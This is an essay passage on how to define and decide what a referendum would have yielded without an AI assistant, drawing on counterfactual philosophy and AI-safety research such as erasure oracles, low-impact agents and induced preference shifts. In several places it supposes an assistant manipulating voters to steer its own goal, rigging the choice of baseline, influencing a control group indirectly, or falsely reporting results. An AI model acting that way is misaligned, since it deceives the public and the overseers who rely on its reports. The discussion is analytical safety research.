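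The argument from chance does not require baselines to disagree, and it applies much more widely. By Hájek's standard, it is false that the reform would have passed with the rival's AI, because it would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and it is false that the holiday would have won. The standard even makes it false that Hájek would come down if he jumped, since quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that he wouldn't. The problem would remain if determinism were true, because "voters relied on a rebuilt press" doesn't specify everything they read.

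Counterfactual scepticism is the view that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, and most philosophers reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Karen Lewis argues that we ignore far-fetched possibilities in ordinary conversation, so "I would come down" is true there. Critics answer that she must either reject the physics that implies some chance of not coming down or deny that an event with some chance of happening might happen. *Should We Be Skeptics or Contextualists About Counterfactual Conditionals?* compares the drawbacks of her kind of view with those of scepticism. Alexander Kocurek argues that Hájek's reasoning shows only that most ordinary counterfactuals are unsettled, as many people think statements about tomorrow are.

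Ignoring far-fetched possibilities would give a determinate answer about the holiday vote but not about the pension vote. We can reasonably ignore the holiday vote's 3 in 10 million chance of defeat. But the pension vote is close, and nobody discussing a close referendum could dismiss the possibility of a scandal in the last week of the campaign as far-fetched or irrelevant.

The same difference matters for a more recent criticism. Boylan, in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, argues that anyone who accepts Hájek's view has to give up most knowledge of the future. Suppose a woman sees a plate slip from a friend's grasp but can't tell from which hand. She knows that it will smash, so she also knows that either he didn't drop it with his left hand or it will smash. Boylan thinks that someone who knows an "either … or" like this, and hasn't ruled out the left hand, also knows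 the corresponding "if": if he dropped it with his left hand, it will smash. But there is a tiny chance that a plate dropped with the left hand won't smash. If such a chance makes "it would smash" false, it should make this "if" statement false too. Nobody can know something false, so the woman didn't, after all, know that the plate would smash.

The argument applies to the holiday vote. On the eve of the poll, an election official knows that the holiday will win, but not whether it will rain. She therefore knows that if it rains, the holiday will win. Hájek's reasoning would make that conditional false because there is a tiny chance of an upset, and so she wouldn't know that the holiday will win. Boylan finds this consequence unacceptable and concludes that many ordinary counterfactuals are true and that we know them.

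That seems a good reason to reject scepticism about the holiday vote, but it gives little support to a claim about the pension vote. Nobody who gave the pension reform an 84% chance would say on the eve of the vote that she knew it would pass, so there is no knowledge to lose. Boylan also concedes to the sceptic that once a counterfactual can be true despite a small chance of the opposite, it is hard to explain why it can't be true despite a large one. Someone who accepts that it can be true despite a large one could say that there is a fact about how the pension vote would have gone, whatever its chances were.

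### Free choice

A different argument for the same conclusion begins with free will. In *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, the philosopher Robert Adams (1977) discusses a dispute between Jesuits and Dominicans that began in the 1580s. The Jesuits held that God has "middle knowledge", which is knowledge of what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. They considered an action free if neither logic nor prior causes made it inevitable.

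The Jesuits' favourite evidence was a story from the first book of Samuel. David is in the city of Keilah and asks God whether Saul will attack it and whether the townspeople will hand him over. God says yes to both. David leaves, so neither happens. The Jesuits concluded that God knew what Saul and the townspeople would freely have done if David had stayed.

Adams doubts that there was anything to know. A prediction can be true because the event it predicts later happens, but this siege never happened. Nothing made it inevitable either, because Saul was free. Saul's character and intentions support only the claim that he would probably have besieged the city, since a free person can act out of character or change his mind. Adams points out that this was enough for David to decide to leave.

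The losing side's claim about the referendum faces the same difficulty for each of several million voters. A voter's loyalties, income and fear of poverty may make it probable that she would have voted no after reading the newspapers, but if she is free they don't make it certain. With so many voters, the overall result can still be very probable. In the holiday vote, the individual uncertainties largely cancel out, so it would be pedantic to add "probably" to the claim that the holiday would have won. In the pension vote, with a rebuilt press, the correct statement on Adams's view is that the reform would probably have passed.

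Adams admits that some cases trouble him. If he had asked a butcher with plenty of ground beef to sell him a pound, there seems to be no doubt that the butcher would freely have done so. Adams can say that there was a minute chance of a refusal, which we normally ignore, or that the butcher's character determined his action after all. He isn't entirely happy with either reply, but he prefers both to saying that something made the sale certain without causing it.

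Adams does accept one kind of counterfactual about free choices, and it matters for the referendum. In an example he takes from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a mayor accepts a bribe of $35,000. Adams agrees that the mayor would also have accepted $36,000. He suggests this is true because the mayor did take a bribe, and a larger offer would not have prevented this or made it less likely.

Many pension voters are like the mayor. A man who had wanted the reform for twenty years voted yes, and he would have been no less likely to do so without the assistant. Suppose that such people account for 51 of the 54 points in the yes vote, whichever baseline we choose. Then the reform would have passed without the assistant, even if its answers had swayed everyone else. If they account for only 48 points, the result depends on people whose choices the assistant did affect, and Adams's view lets us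 say only what would probably have happened. The more an electorate relies on an AI, the fewer of its voters are likely to have made choices that the AI did nothing to encourage.

Unlike the argument about baselines, this one works only if people's choices are free in the Jesuits' sense. Many philosophers think that freedom is compatible with prior causes determining what we do. If they are right, a complete enough description of a voter and her surroundings might determine her vote, though the phrase "without the AI" still wouldn't provide that description.

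### A fact that nobody can know

There may be a fact about how the country would have voted that we can't discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes a view of this sort to the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson. He argues that when an event might not have happened, it can still be true that it would have happened, but we can't know that it would. He appeals to "counterfacts", which are facts about what would have happened that don't consist in anything more basic, such as chances or similarities between worlds. On this view, either Tweedledee or Tweedledum was right about the coin they never tossed.

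Adams discusses a much older version. The Jesuit Francisco Suárez held that each possible person has either the property of being someone who would freely do a certain thing in a certain situation, or the property of being someone who would not. On his view, nothing else about the person explains which property they have. Adams says he has no idea what such a property would be, but concedes that it is very hard to refute someone who claims to understand it.

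Otte (1987), in *A defense of middle knowledge*, replies that Adams has not shown such statements to be necessarily false, but admits to not having shown that they are possibly true. Some defenders add that statements about the future are no better off, since nothing today settles what a free person will do tomorrow. Hunt (1990), in *Middle knowledge*, rejects this comparison because the two cases differ significantly. Adams's remark about predictions suggests one important difference. Someone who said the day before the referendum that the reform would pass was right because of the count the next night, but there will never be a count for the vote without the assistant.

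Nobody has shown that primitive facts of this kind are impossible. But even if there were one for every baseline, which would answer the argument from chance, different baselines would still give different results. The reform might, for instance, have failed with a silent assistant and passed with the leaflet.

A believer in counterfacts could say that there is also a primitive fact about what would have happened "without the AI", with no baseline specified. That fact would settle both what replaced the assistant and how the vote went, so a determinate answer would not require every baseline to give the same result. This position is consistent, but the fact may not answer anyone's question. Perhaps a rival's AI would have taken over and the reform would have passed. The neighbour who objects to machines would then learn only what voters would have done under the influence of another machine.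 She would have to ask again about the press, which means choosing a baseline.

It is also hard to see how a hidden fact would matter to an AI trying to serve the voters. The AI's best evidence about that fact would be the chances in the table, and it would use those even if it didn't believe in hidden facts.

### Newspapers and television

Newspapers and television have also supplied voters with most of what they knew about politics. If there is no answer to how the pension vote would have gone without the AI, the same reasoning seems to imply that there is no answer to how earlier votes would have gone without newspapers or television. People ask that kind of question all the time, which suggests that the argument rules out too much.

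Most of these questions are fairly narrow, however. They concern one article, one broadcast or one newspaper's endorsement, with everything else unchanged. Similar questions about the assistant are no harder. We can ask whether the reform would have failed if the assistant had given the correct figure for the cost of the old scheme, and there is little doubt what we should imagine.

The question of how a country would have voted with no newspapers at all is much more like the question about AI. When New Yorkers lost their usual newspapers in 1945, they had radio news, magazines and a few minor papers, and a longer strike might have given them new dailies. In a close vote, there might well have been no answer to how the city would have voted "without newspapers" until someone specified which of these it had instead. The argument does extend to older media in such cases, which seems right.

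A simple model shows how the problem depends on the AI's share of what voters know. Let s be the share of information about the reform that voters get from the AI, and suppose that

yes vote = 52 + s × d

Here 52 is the percentage who would vote yes if they got all their information from the rebuilt press and search engines. The number d shows how far a baseline would move the vote from there if the AI had supplied everything. It is −6.25 for the silent assistant, −3.75 for the overnight switch-off, 0 for the rebuilt press, 1.25 for the leaflet and 5 for the rival's AI. With s at 80%, the formula gives the five expected votes in the earlier table. With smaller shares, the baselines are closer together:

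| AI's share of voters' information | Lowest and highest expected yes vote | Lowest and highest chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.7% and 52.3% | 80% and 87% |
| 20% | 50.8% and 53% | 65% and 93% |
| 40% | 49.5% and 54% | 40% and 98% |
| 80% | 47% and 56% | 7% and 99.9% |

The gap between the baselines grows steadily with the AI's share, but the winner can suddenly differ between them. In this example, the reform has a majority under every baseline until the AI's share reaches 32%, when the expected vote with a silent assistant falls below half. If the starting figure were 50.5% instead of 52%, this would happen at a share of only 8%, which a popular newspaper could easily have. If it were 60%, the expected vote would stay above half even if voters got everything they knew from the AI.

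On this model, the AI differs from a newspaper in degree. The model is crude, and the AI's share of voters' information is only a rough guide to how far apart the baselines are. If voters' heavy use of the assistant has driven newspapers out of business, it is less clear what would replace the assistant, and the baselines may diverge faster than the formula implies. But the baselines could stay close even in a country that relied on the AI for everything, if every possible replacement would have reported the same costings in much the same way.

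A few features might also make AI different in kind from earlier sources of information, but each seems to have a precedent. The assistant had a separate conversation with each voter, which is harder to imagine replacing than a newspaper's single text, but friends and local party workers have always adapted what they say about politics to their listener. A state broadcaster with a monopoly would raise the same difficulty as one company supplying the answers. If an AI had informed a country for several generations, it might be part of what makes that public the one it is, but the same might be true of the printing press.

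The clearest difference is that the assistant has to act on the answer. It has been told to carry out the decision that voters would have made without it, and on the morning after the referendum it has to run either the old pension scheme or the new one, even if there is no answer. Newspapers have no such instruction, and a historian who finds no answer to how an election would have gone without television can say so and move on.

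## Ways to give the question an answer

People can agree on a similar question that has an answer, even if there is no fact about how they would have voted without the assistant. For example, two sisters who inherit a house and disagree about its value may decide to accept one surveyor's figure. That figure lets them divide the estate, whether or not they believe the house had an exact value before the surveyor arrived.

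### Agreeing on a baseline in advance

The equivalent for the referendum is to write a baseline into the law before the vote. The law might define "without the AI" as the case where the assistant answered every question about the reform by repeating the official leaflet, starting the day the government called the referendum. On the earlier figures, the reform would then have a 93% chance of passing. The law would also have to specify how the assistant should act on a probability, for example by carrying out the more likely result. The assistant would then have a definite goal, which it couldn't change by campaigning because the leaflet rule is a default policy.

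The sisters' agreement seems fair partly because they made it before either knew the figure. The two campaigns might likewise accept a baseline before knowing what result it would give, but this works best the first time. After a few referendums, people will have noticed that the leaflet baseline tends to favour the government, which writes the leaflet.

It also matters who chooses the baseline. If voters choose it, they will get most of their information about the options from the assistant. If the reformed scheme is easier to run, the assistant has a reason to present the leaflet baseline sympathetically and dwell on the drawbacks of the others. It could then rig the choice of baseline, just as it could rig the referendum. Using the baseline that voters would have chosen without the AI requires a second baseline for that choice, then a third for the second, and so on. To end the regress,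 someone has to choose a baseline without asking what uninfluenced voters would have chosen.

If voters choose the baseline before the assistant's release, the assistant can't have influenced them, but their choice will become outdated. Suppose they picked the public broadcaster's evening news, which six million people watched at the time. Five years later it has 300,000 viewers, and its editors use an AI to write most of the bulletins. If the baseline is still that programme, it now includes a lot of AI-written news. If officials substitute whatever programme has taken its place, they are choosing a new baseline after five years in which the assistant could have influenced the choice.

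The company that built the assistant could keep the baseline up to date. But the reform has a 7% chance if the baseline is silence and a 99.9% chance if it is a rival's AI, so a company that can choose between them is deciding what counts as the will of the people. It would have this power even if it had no opinion about pensions. A parliament or a court that set the baseline would have the same power, though voters can at least remove a parliament.

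Everitt and colleagues describe a design that would help with an ageing baseline. Their proposed agent always plans as if the current method of learning its goal will stay in force, although people remain free to change the method. Because its plans ignore possible changes, the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing one. A country could then let voters revise the baseline every few years without giving the assistant a motive to campaign for or against the revision.

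The proposal assumes, among other things, that the agent's goal affects the world only through what the agent does. This is doubtful for a baseline that newspapers discuss and parties fight over, because a union might call a strike as soon as it learns which baseline the assistant will use. And an assistant with no motive to steer the revision would still supply most of what voters know about it. The design deals with deliberate manipulation, which is probably the worse danger, but it doesn't produce an uninfluenced choice.

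### Making the AI's absence a real event

Another approach is to make the AI absent at random some of the time, so that "without the AI" describes something that actually happens. The best-developed version concerns an oracle, an AI that only answers questions.

An oracle that earns a reward for accurate forecasts has a reason to make forecasts that come true because people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove this reason with an "erasure event". The oracle writes its answer, and then a random process decides whether anyone will see it. Usually people do see it, but the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally the process erases the answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle according to how accurate it was. The reward is

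I_E × S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, F is the true figure, o is the oracle's answer, and S is an accuracy score, such as −(F − o)². The oracle can receive a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict what the profits of 26 fictional companies would be if nobody saw the predictions. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the network predicts 6. For a prediction that people read to be correct, it would have to be 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The trained network's error fell to zero when nobody read its predictions but not when people did, which was the intended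 result.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the method with the same kind of two-world diagram that Everitt and colleagues use for their safe policy. It suggests the approach could remove bad incentives in many other settings.

This would work well for one published forecast of the pension vote. There was a real chance that nobody would read the forecast, and everything else in the campaign stays the same until the forecast is erased. A country that holds many local referendums could erase one forecast in fifty and check the oracle against the results.

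Even for a single answer, people have to specify the question fully and measure the outcome whenever an erasure happens. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they have to test the treatment after an erasure, even though they never saw the oracle's advice. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Voters who open a rival's app when their assistant is silent are also consulting a second oracle, so the question of what replaces the AI arises again.

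*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model that the AI uses to choose its answer, so nobody has to throw away a real answer. But then the AI's absence never really happens, and for something as complicated as a referendum, whoever builds the model has to decide what people in it do without the AI.

Erasure is much less suitable for an assistant that informs the public for years. Suppose the assistant gave each voter 2,000 answers over five years and erased each answer with a probability of one in a thousand. The typical voter would miss two. A particular voter's chance of missing all 2,000 would be 10^−6,000, so no voter would ever go entirely without the assistant. The erasures would show the effect of losing one answer while keeping the rest, which may be close to nothing even if the answers had a large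 effect together. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require each task to be a separate episode, with the reward settled at the end. The episodes aren't separate if the assistant's answers this year shape how people think about pensions, and so what they ask next year.

We could instead leave the whole release to chance. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) defines an AI's impact by comparing the world where it is turned on with the world where it isn't. The signal that turns the AI on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. As in Krakovna and colleagues' work on side effects, the AI loses reward in proportion to its impact. In one version, the impact is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any outcome on a long list. If the only outcome on the list were the reform passing, and the reform had a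 90% chance of passing with the assistant and a 40% chance without it, the impact would be 0.5.

This gives the AI's absence a date and a cause, both unrelated to pensions, and lets the imagined history start without a miracle. The designers can make the chance of a blocked signal as small as they like, because the probability of a yes vote given a blocked signal doesn't depend on how likely the blockage was. But the signal will almost certainly get through, and then nobody observes the other history. The gas makes the meaning of "without the AI" clearer but provides no evidence about how people would have voted.

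The meaning may also be the wrong one. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people who find that the AI hasn't started will probably just try again. The AI-free history would then be one in which the company released the assistant a day late. To rule that out, someone would have to stipulate that nobody tries again. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is on, but nobody could do that with an assistant that most of the country consults.

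Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a close election in which an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. He votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They don't count this as a high impact, because many small things could have swung such an election. They want to count only changes that someone could have predicted. For the pension vote, this seems a sensible way to separate a real tendency in the assistant's answers from chance events in the campaign.

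They also warn that several AIs can have a large combined impact even if each has a small one. Suppose a reform would get 49.5% of the vote without AI assistants, and six companies' assistants each add 0.75 points, bringing it to 54%. Without any one of them it would still get 53.25%, so each company can truthfully say that the reform would have passed without its product. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, concludes that even defining low impact poses many problems.

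### Estimating where opinion would have gone

If nobody can remove the AI, researchers might estimate how opinion would have developed without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worked on a smaller problem of this kind in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender system chooses which posts or videos to show people, and its choices can change what they like. The researchers trained a model on records of what one system had shown its users and what the users had chosen, then used the model to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a different system.

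To judge whether a change in users' preferences was suspicious, Carroll and colleagues needed something to compare it with. They considered users' initial preferences, but call this a very crude choice because people change their minds anyway. They also considered the "natural" course of preferences, which would ideally be how preferences develop in people who can see and take in everything available. Nobody can collect data on such people, so Carroll and colleagues used the preferences that users would develop if the system showed them items at random.

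All the users in their experiments were simulated. A recommender that planned for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But when the researchers scored the same recommendations by users' natural preferences, the long-term recommender got −1.09 and the short-term one got 2.01. The long-term recommender had moved users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. When the researchers penalized it for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences, the long-term recommender's engagement score fell to 5.28 and its score by natural preferences rose to 4.57.

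The method worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of the users instead of the true rules. This is encouraging because nobody knows the true rules for real people. But the researchers had designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating users, and their model assumed a known link between what users prefer and what they choose. Carroll and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the results would carry over to real users, whose preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world. Views on pensions depend heavily on such beliefs.

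Random selection is also a strange baseline for a referendum. Suppose the country's websites carry 1,000 articles about the reform, and 700 support it because the yes campaign used AI to write them cheaply. About 70% of the articles a voter reads at random will favour the reform. Random selection removes the influence of whoever chooses the articles, but a campaign can still influence voters by publishing more of them, since forty versions of one press release count as forty articles.

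Even a perfect estimate of the natural course would not settle whether an AI should follow it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can change the preferences by which people judge them. In one example, an AI can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy video, which scores −100, but it changes him, and each later one scores 100. An agent that adds up his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it has at least three turns. Judging the agent by Bob's natural preferences, the ones he would have had if the AI had done nothing, solves this problem.

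Serving the preferences people would have without AI doesn't always serve them well. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he won't become one without encouragement and would hate the life if he did. An AI that serves his natural preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Similarly, a country might vote for later retirement and regret it once people had to work the extra years. An assistant that served only the opinion people would have held without AI would continue to support the policy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing. They also show that the same influence can seem welcome when the story in an example changes but the mathematics doesn't. An estimate of what people would have thought without AI can show how far the assistant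 moved them, but somebody still has to judge whether it misled them or taught them something.

More recent work measures or limits AI's influence but does not settle what to compare it with. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated several options before and after talking to an AI. Those who talked to a manipulative AI came to rate the best option lower and the harmful ones higher. The comparison group also talked to an AI, so the experiment measures the effect of manipulation rather than the effect of AI itself.

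*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far an AI may move someone's preferences from a baseline, both in a single step and over a whole period. It adds that the appropriate baseline depends on people's culture and stage of development. The choice of baseline could decide whether an assistant stays within its limit. Suppose a regulator allows the assistant to move the pension vote by three points. The actual yes vote was 54%, which is one point above the 53% expected with the official leaflet and seven points above the 47% expected with silence, so the assistant complies only if the leaflet is the baseline.

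### Keeping some people without AI

Researchers could get better evidence by randomly choosing a group of people to go without the assistant from the day of its release. If they kept to the rules, they would have no personal history with the assistant, unlike people who give it up just before a vote. This would remove much of the difficulty about when the AI-free history begins. But the group would still live in a country where nearly everyone else used the assistant.

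Suppose 45% of both the country and the group without the assistant favour later retirement when the assistant is released. Five years later, support is 54% in the country and 49% in the group. The five-point gap reflects only people's own use of the assistant, because other people's use can also affect the group (interference). The group's four-point rise is harder to interpret. Some of it may have happened without the assistant, because the pension fund's finances got worse. The rest may have come from colleagues who repeated the assistant's arguments, or from newspapers whose reporters used it.

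It would help to vary the proportion of people without the assistant from town to town. Suppose the yes vote is 54% in towns where everyone can use it, 52% where a quarter of people go without it, and 50% where half do. A straight line through these figures gives 46% for a town where nobody uses it. This is better evidence than a single group could provide, but it is still an extrapolation and, like any experiment on towns, it leaves out national effects.

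A random group of 2,000 people would also have a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way, too large to settle a close vote. Some members would drop out or secretly use the assistant, and those who stayed might be unusual. Participants would lose help with tax forms and tenancy disputes for years, so researchers would have to rely on volunteers, who may not resemble the rest of the country.

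A more serious problem arises if the assistant has to serve whatever the group decides, because the group's members then become the most valuable people in the country to persuade. The assistant can't talk to them, but it can talk to their families, their employers and the journalists they read, so it could again rig its own goal by influencing them indirectly. The group is safer as a source of evidence for researchers and regulators than as a substitute electorate whose decisions bind the AI.

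### Reporting a range

We could report the full range of answers consistent with the evidence and defensible assumptions, rather than choose one baseline or estimate. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, for data with gaps. Researchers start with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts and work out every result consistent with them and the data. They then add stronger assumptions one at a time and show how much each narrows the range. Manski stresses that stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible.

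Suppose researchers are confident that, under a particular baseline, 42% of voters would have voted yes and 38% would have voted no. They know nothing about the other 20%. If q is the share of this remaining group who would have voted yes, then

yes vote = 42 + 20q

Since q, the share of the remaining group that would have voted yes, can be anything from 0 to 1, the yes vote is between 42% and 62%, and the reform could pass or fail. If the researchers can also defend the assumption that at least half of this group would have voted yes, the range narrows to 52–62%, and the reform passes. Anyone who doubts the result can see which assumption to dispute.

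Partial identification usually assumes that one true value lies somewhere in the range, but a range across baselines doesn't carry that assumption. Suppose the evidence puts the yes vote at 45% to 49% with a silent assistant and 51% to 55% with the leaflet, for a combined range of 45% to 55%. Better data might narrow these figures to exactly 47% and 53%, but the combined range would still run from 47% to 53% because the question doesn't specify which baseline to use. A good report would keep this source of uncertainty separate from the uncertainty due to limited data.

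An AI could apply the same idea by acting only where all the admissible baselines agree. In the earlier example, it would introduce the extra public holiday, which voters would almost certainly have approved under every baseline. It would neither introduce the pension reform nor treat it as rejected.

Carroll and colleagues propose a similar rule in the 2024 paper, which they call "unambiguous desirability". A policy π passes if

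EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here θ is a state of mind the person could come to have, EU_θ(π) is the expected value of policy π, judged from that state, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The AI may influence the person only if, in every such state, they would consider the expected result at least as good as that of inaction. For pensions, we can replace the states of mind with the goals that the baselines select. The scores below are invented, with inaction set at zero.

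| Action | Score if the goal is the old scheme | Score if the goal is the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors in people's contribution records | 3 | 3 |
| Publish the cost of both schemes each year | 1 | 1 |
| Start raising the retirement age | −10 | 10 |

The assistant can correct the records and publish the costs, but it can't start raising the retirement age. Much of the work of running a pension system is probably like the first two tasks, so the rule leaves the assistant a good deal to do. On the disputed matter itself, the rule may allow only inaction, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. In their conspiracy example, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

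Inaction on pensions also favours one side, because the old scheme, which the no campaign wanted to keep, continues until somebody starts the reform. If the fund is running out of money, waiting may make the eventual cuts larger. Because one baseline that gives a different result is enough to stop the assistant, anyone who likes the present arrangement has a reason to argue that one more baseline is admissible.

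The rule therefore needs a second part for when the baselines give different results. The assistant could reasonably be required to do whatever both schemes require, keep both possible at low cost for a fixed period, and return the decision to parliament with the results for each baseline. Parliament could accept the official count of 54%, or hold another vote after a campaign using information sources that both sides had agreed on. Either way, people who have used the assistant for years would be deciding, but they would do so openly and could change the decision later. The law should also set a default in case parliament misses the deadline, such as letting the official count stand.

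Someone other than the assistant should work out the results for each baseline. Suppose the law says that the official count stands if the baselines disagree and parliament fails to act. An assistant that would rather run the reformed scheme could then secure the reform by falsely reporting that the baselines disagree, even if they all showed that the reform would have failed.
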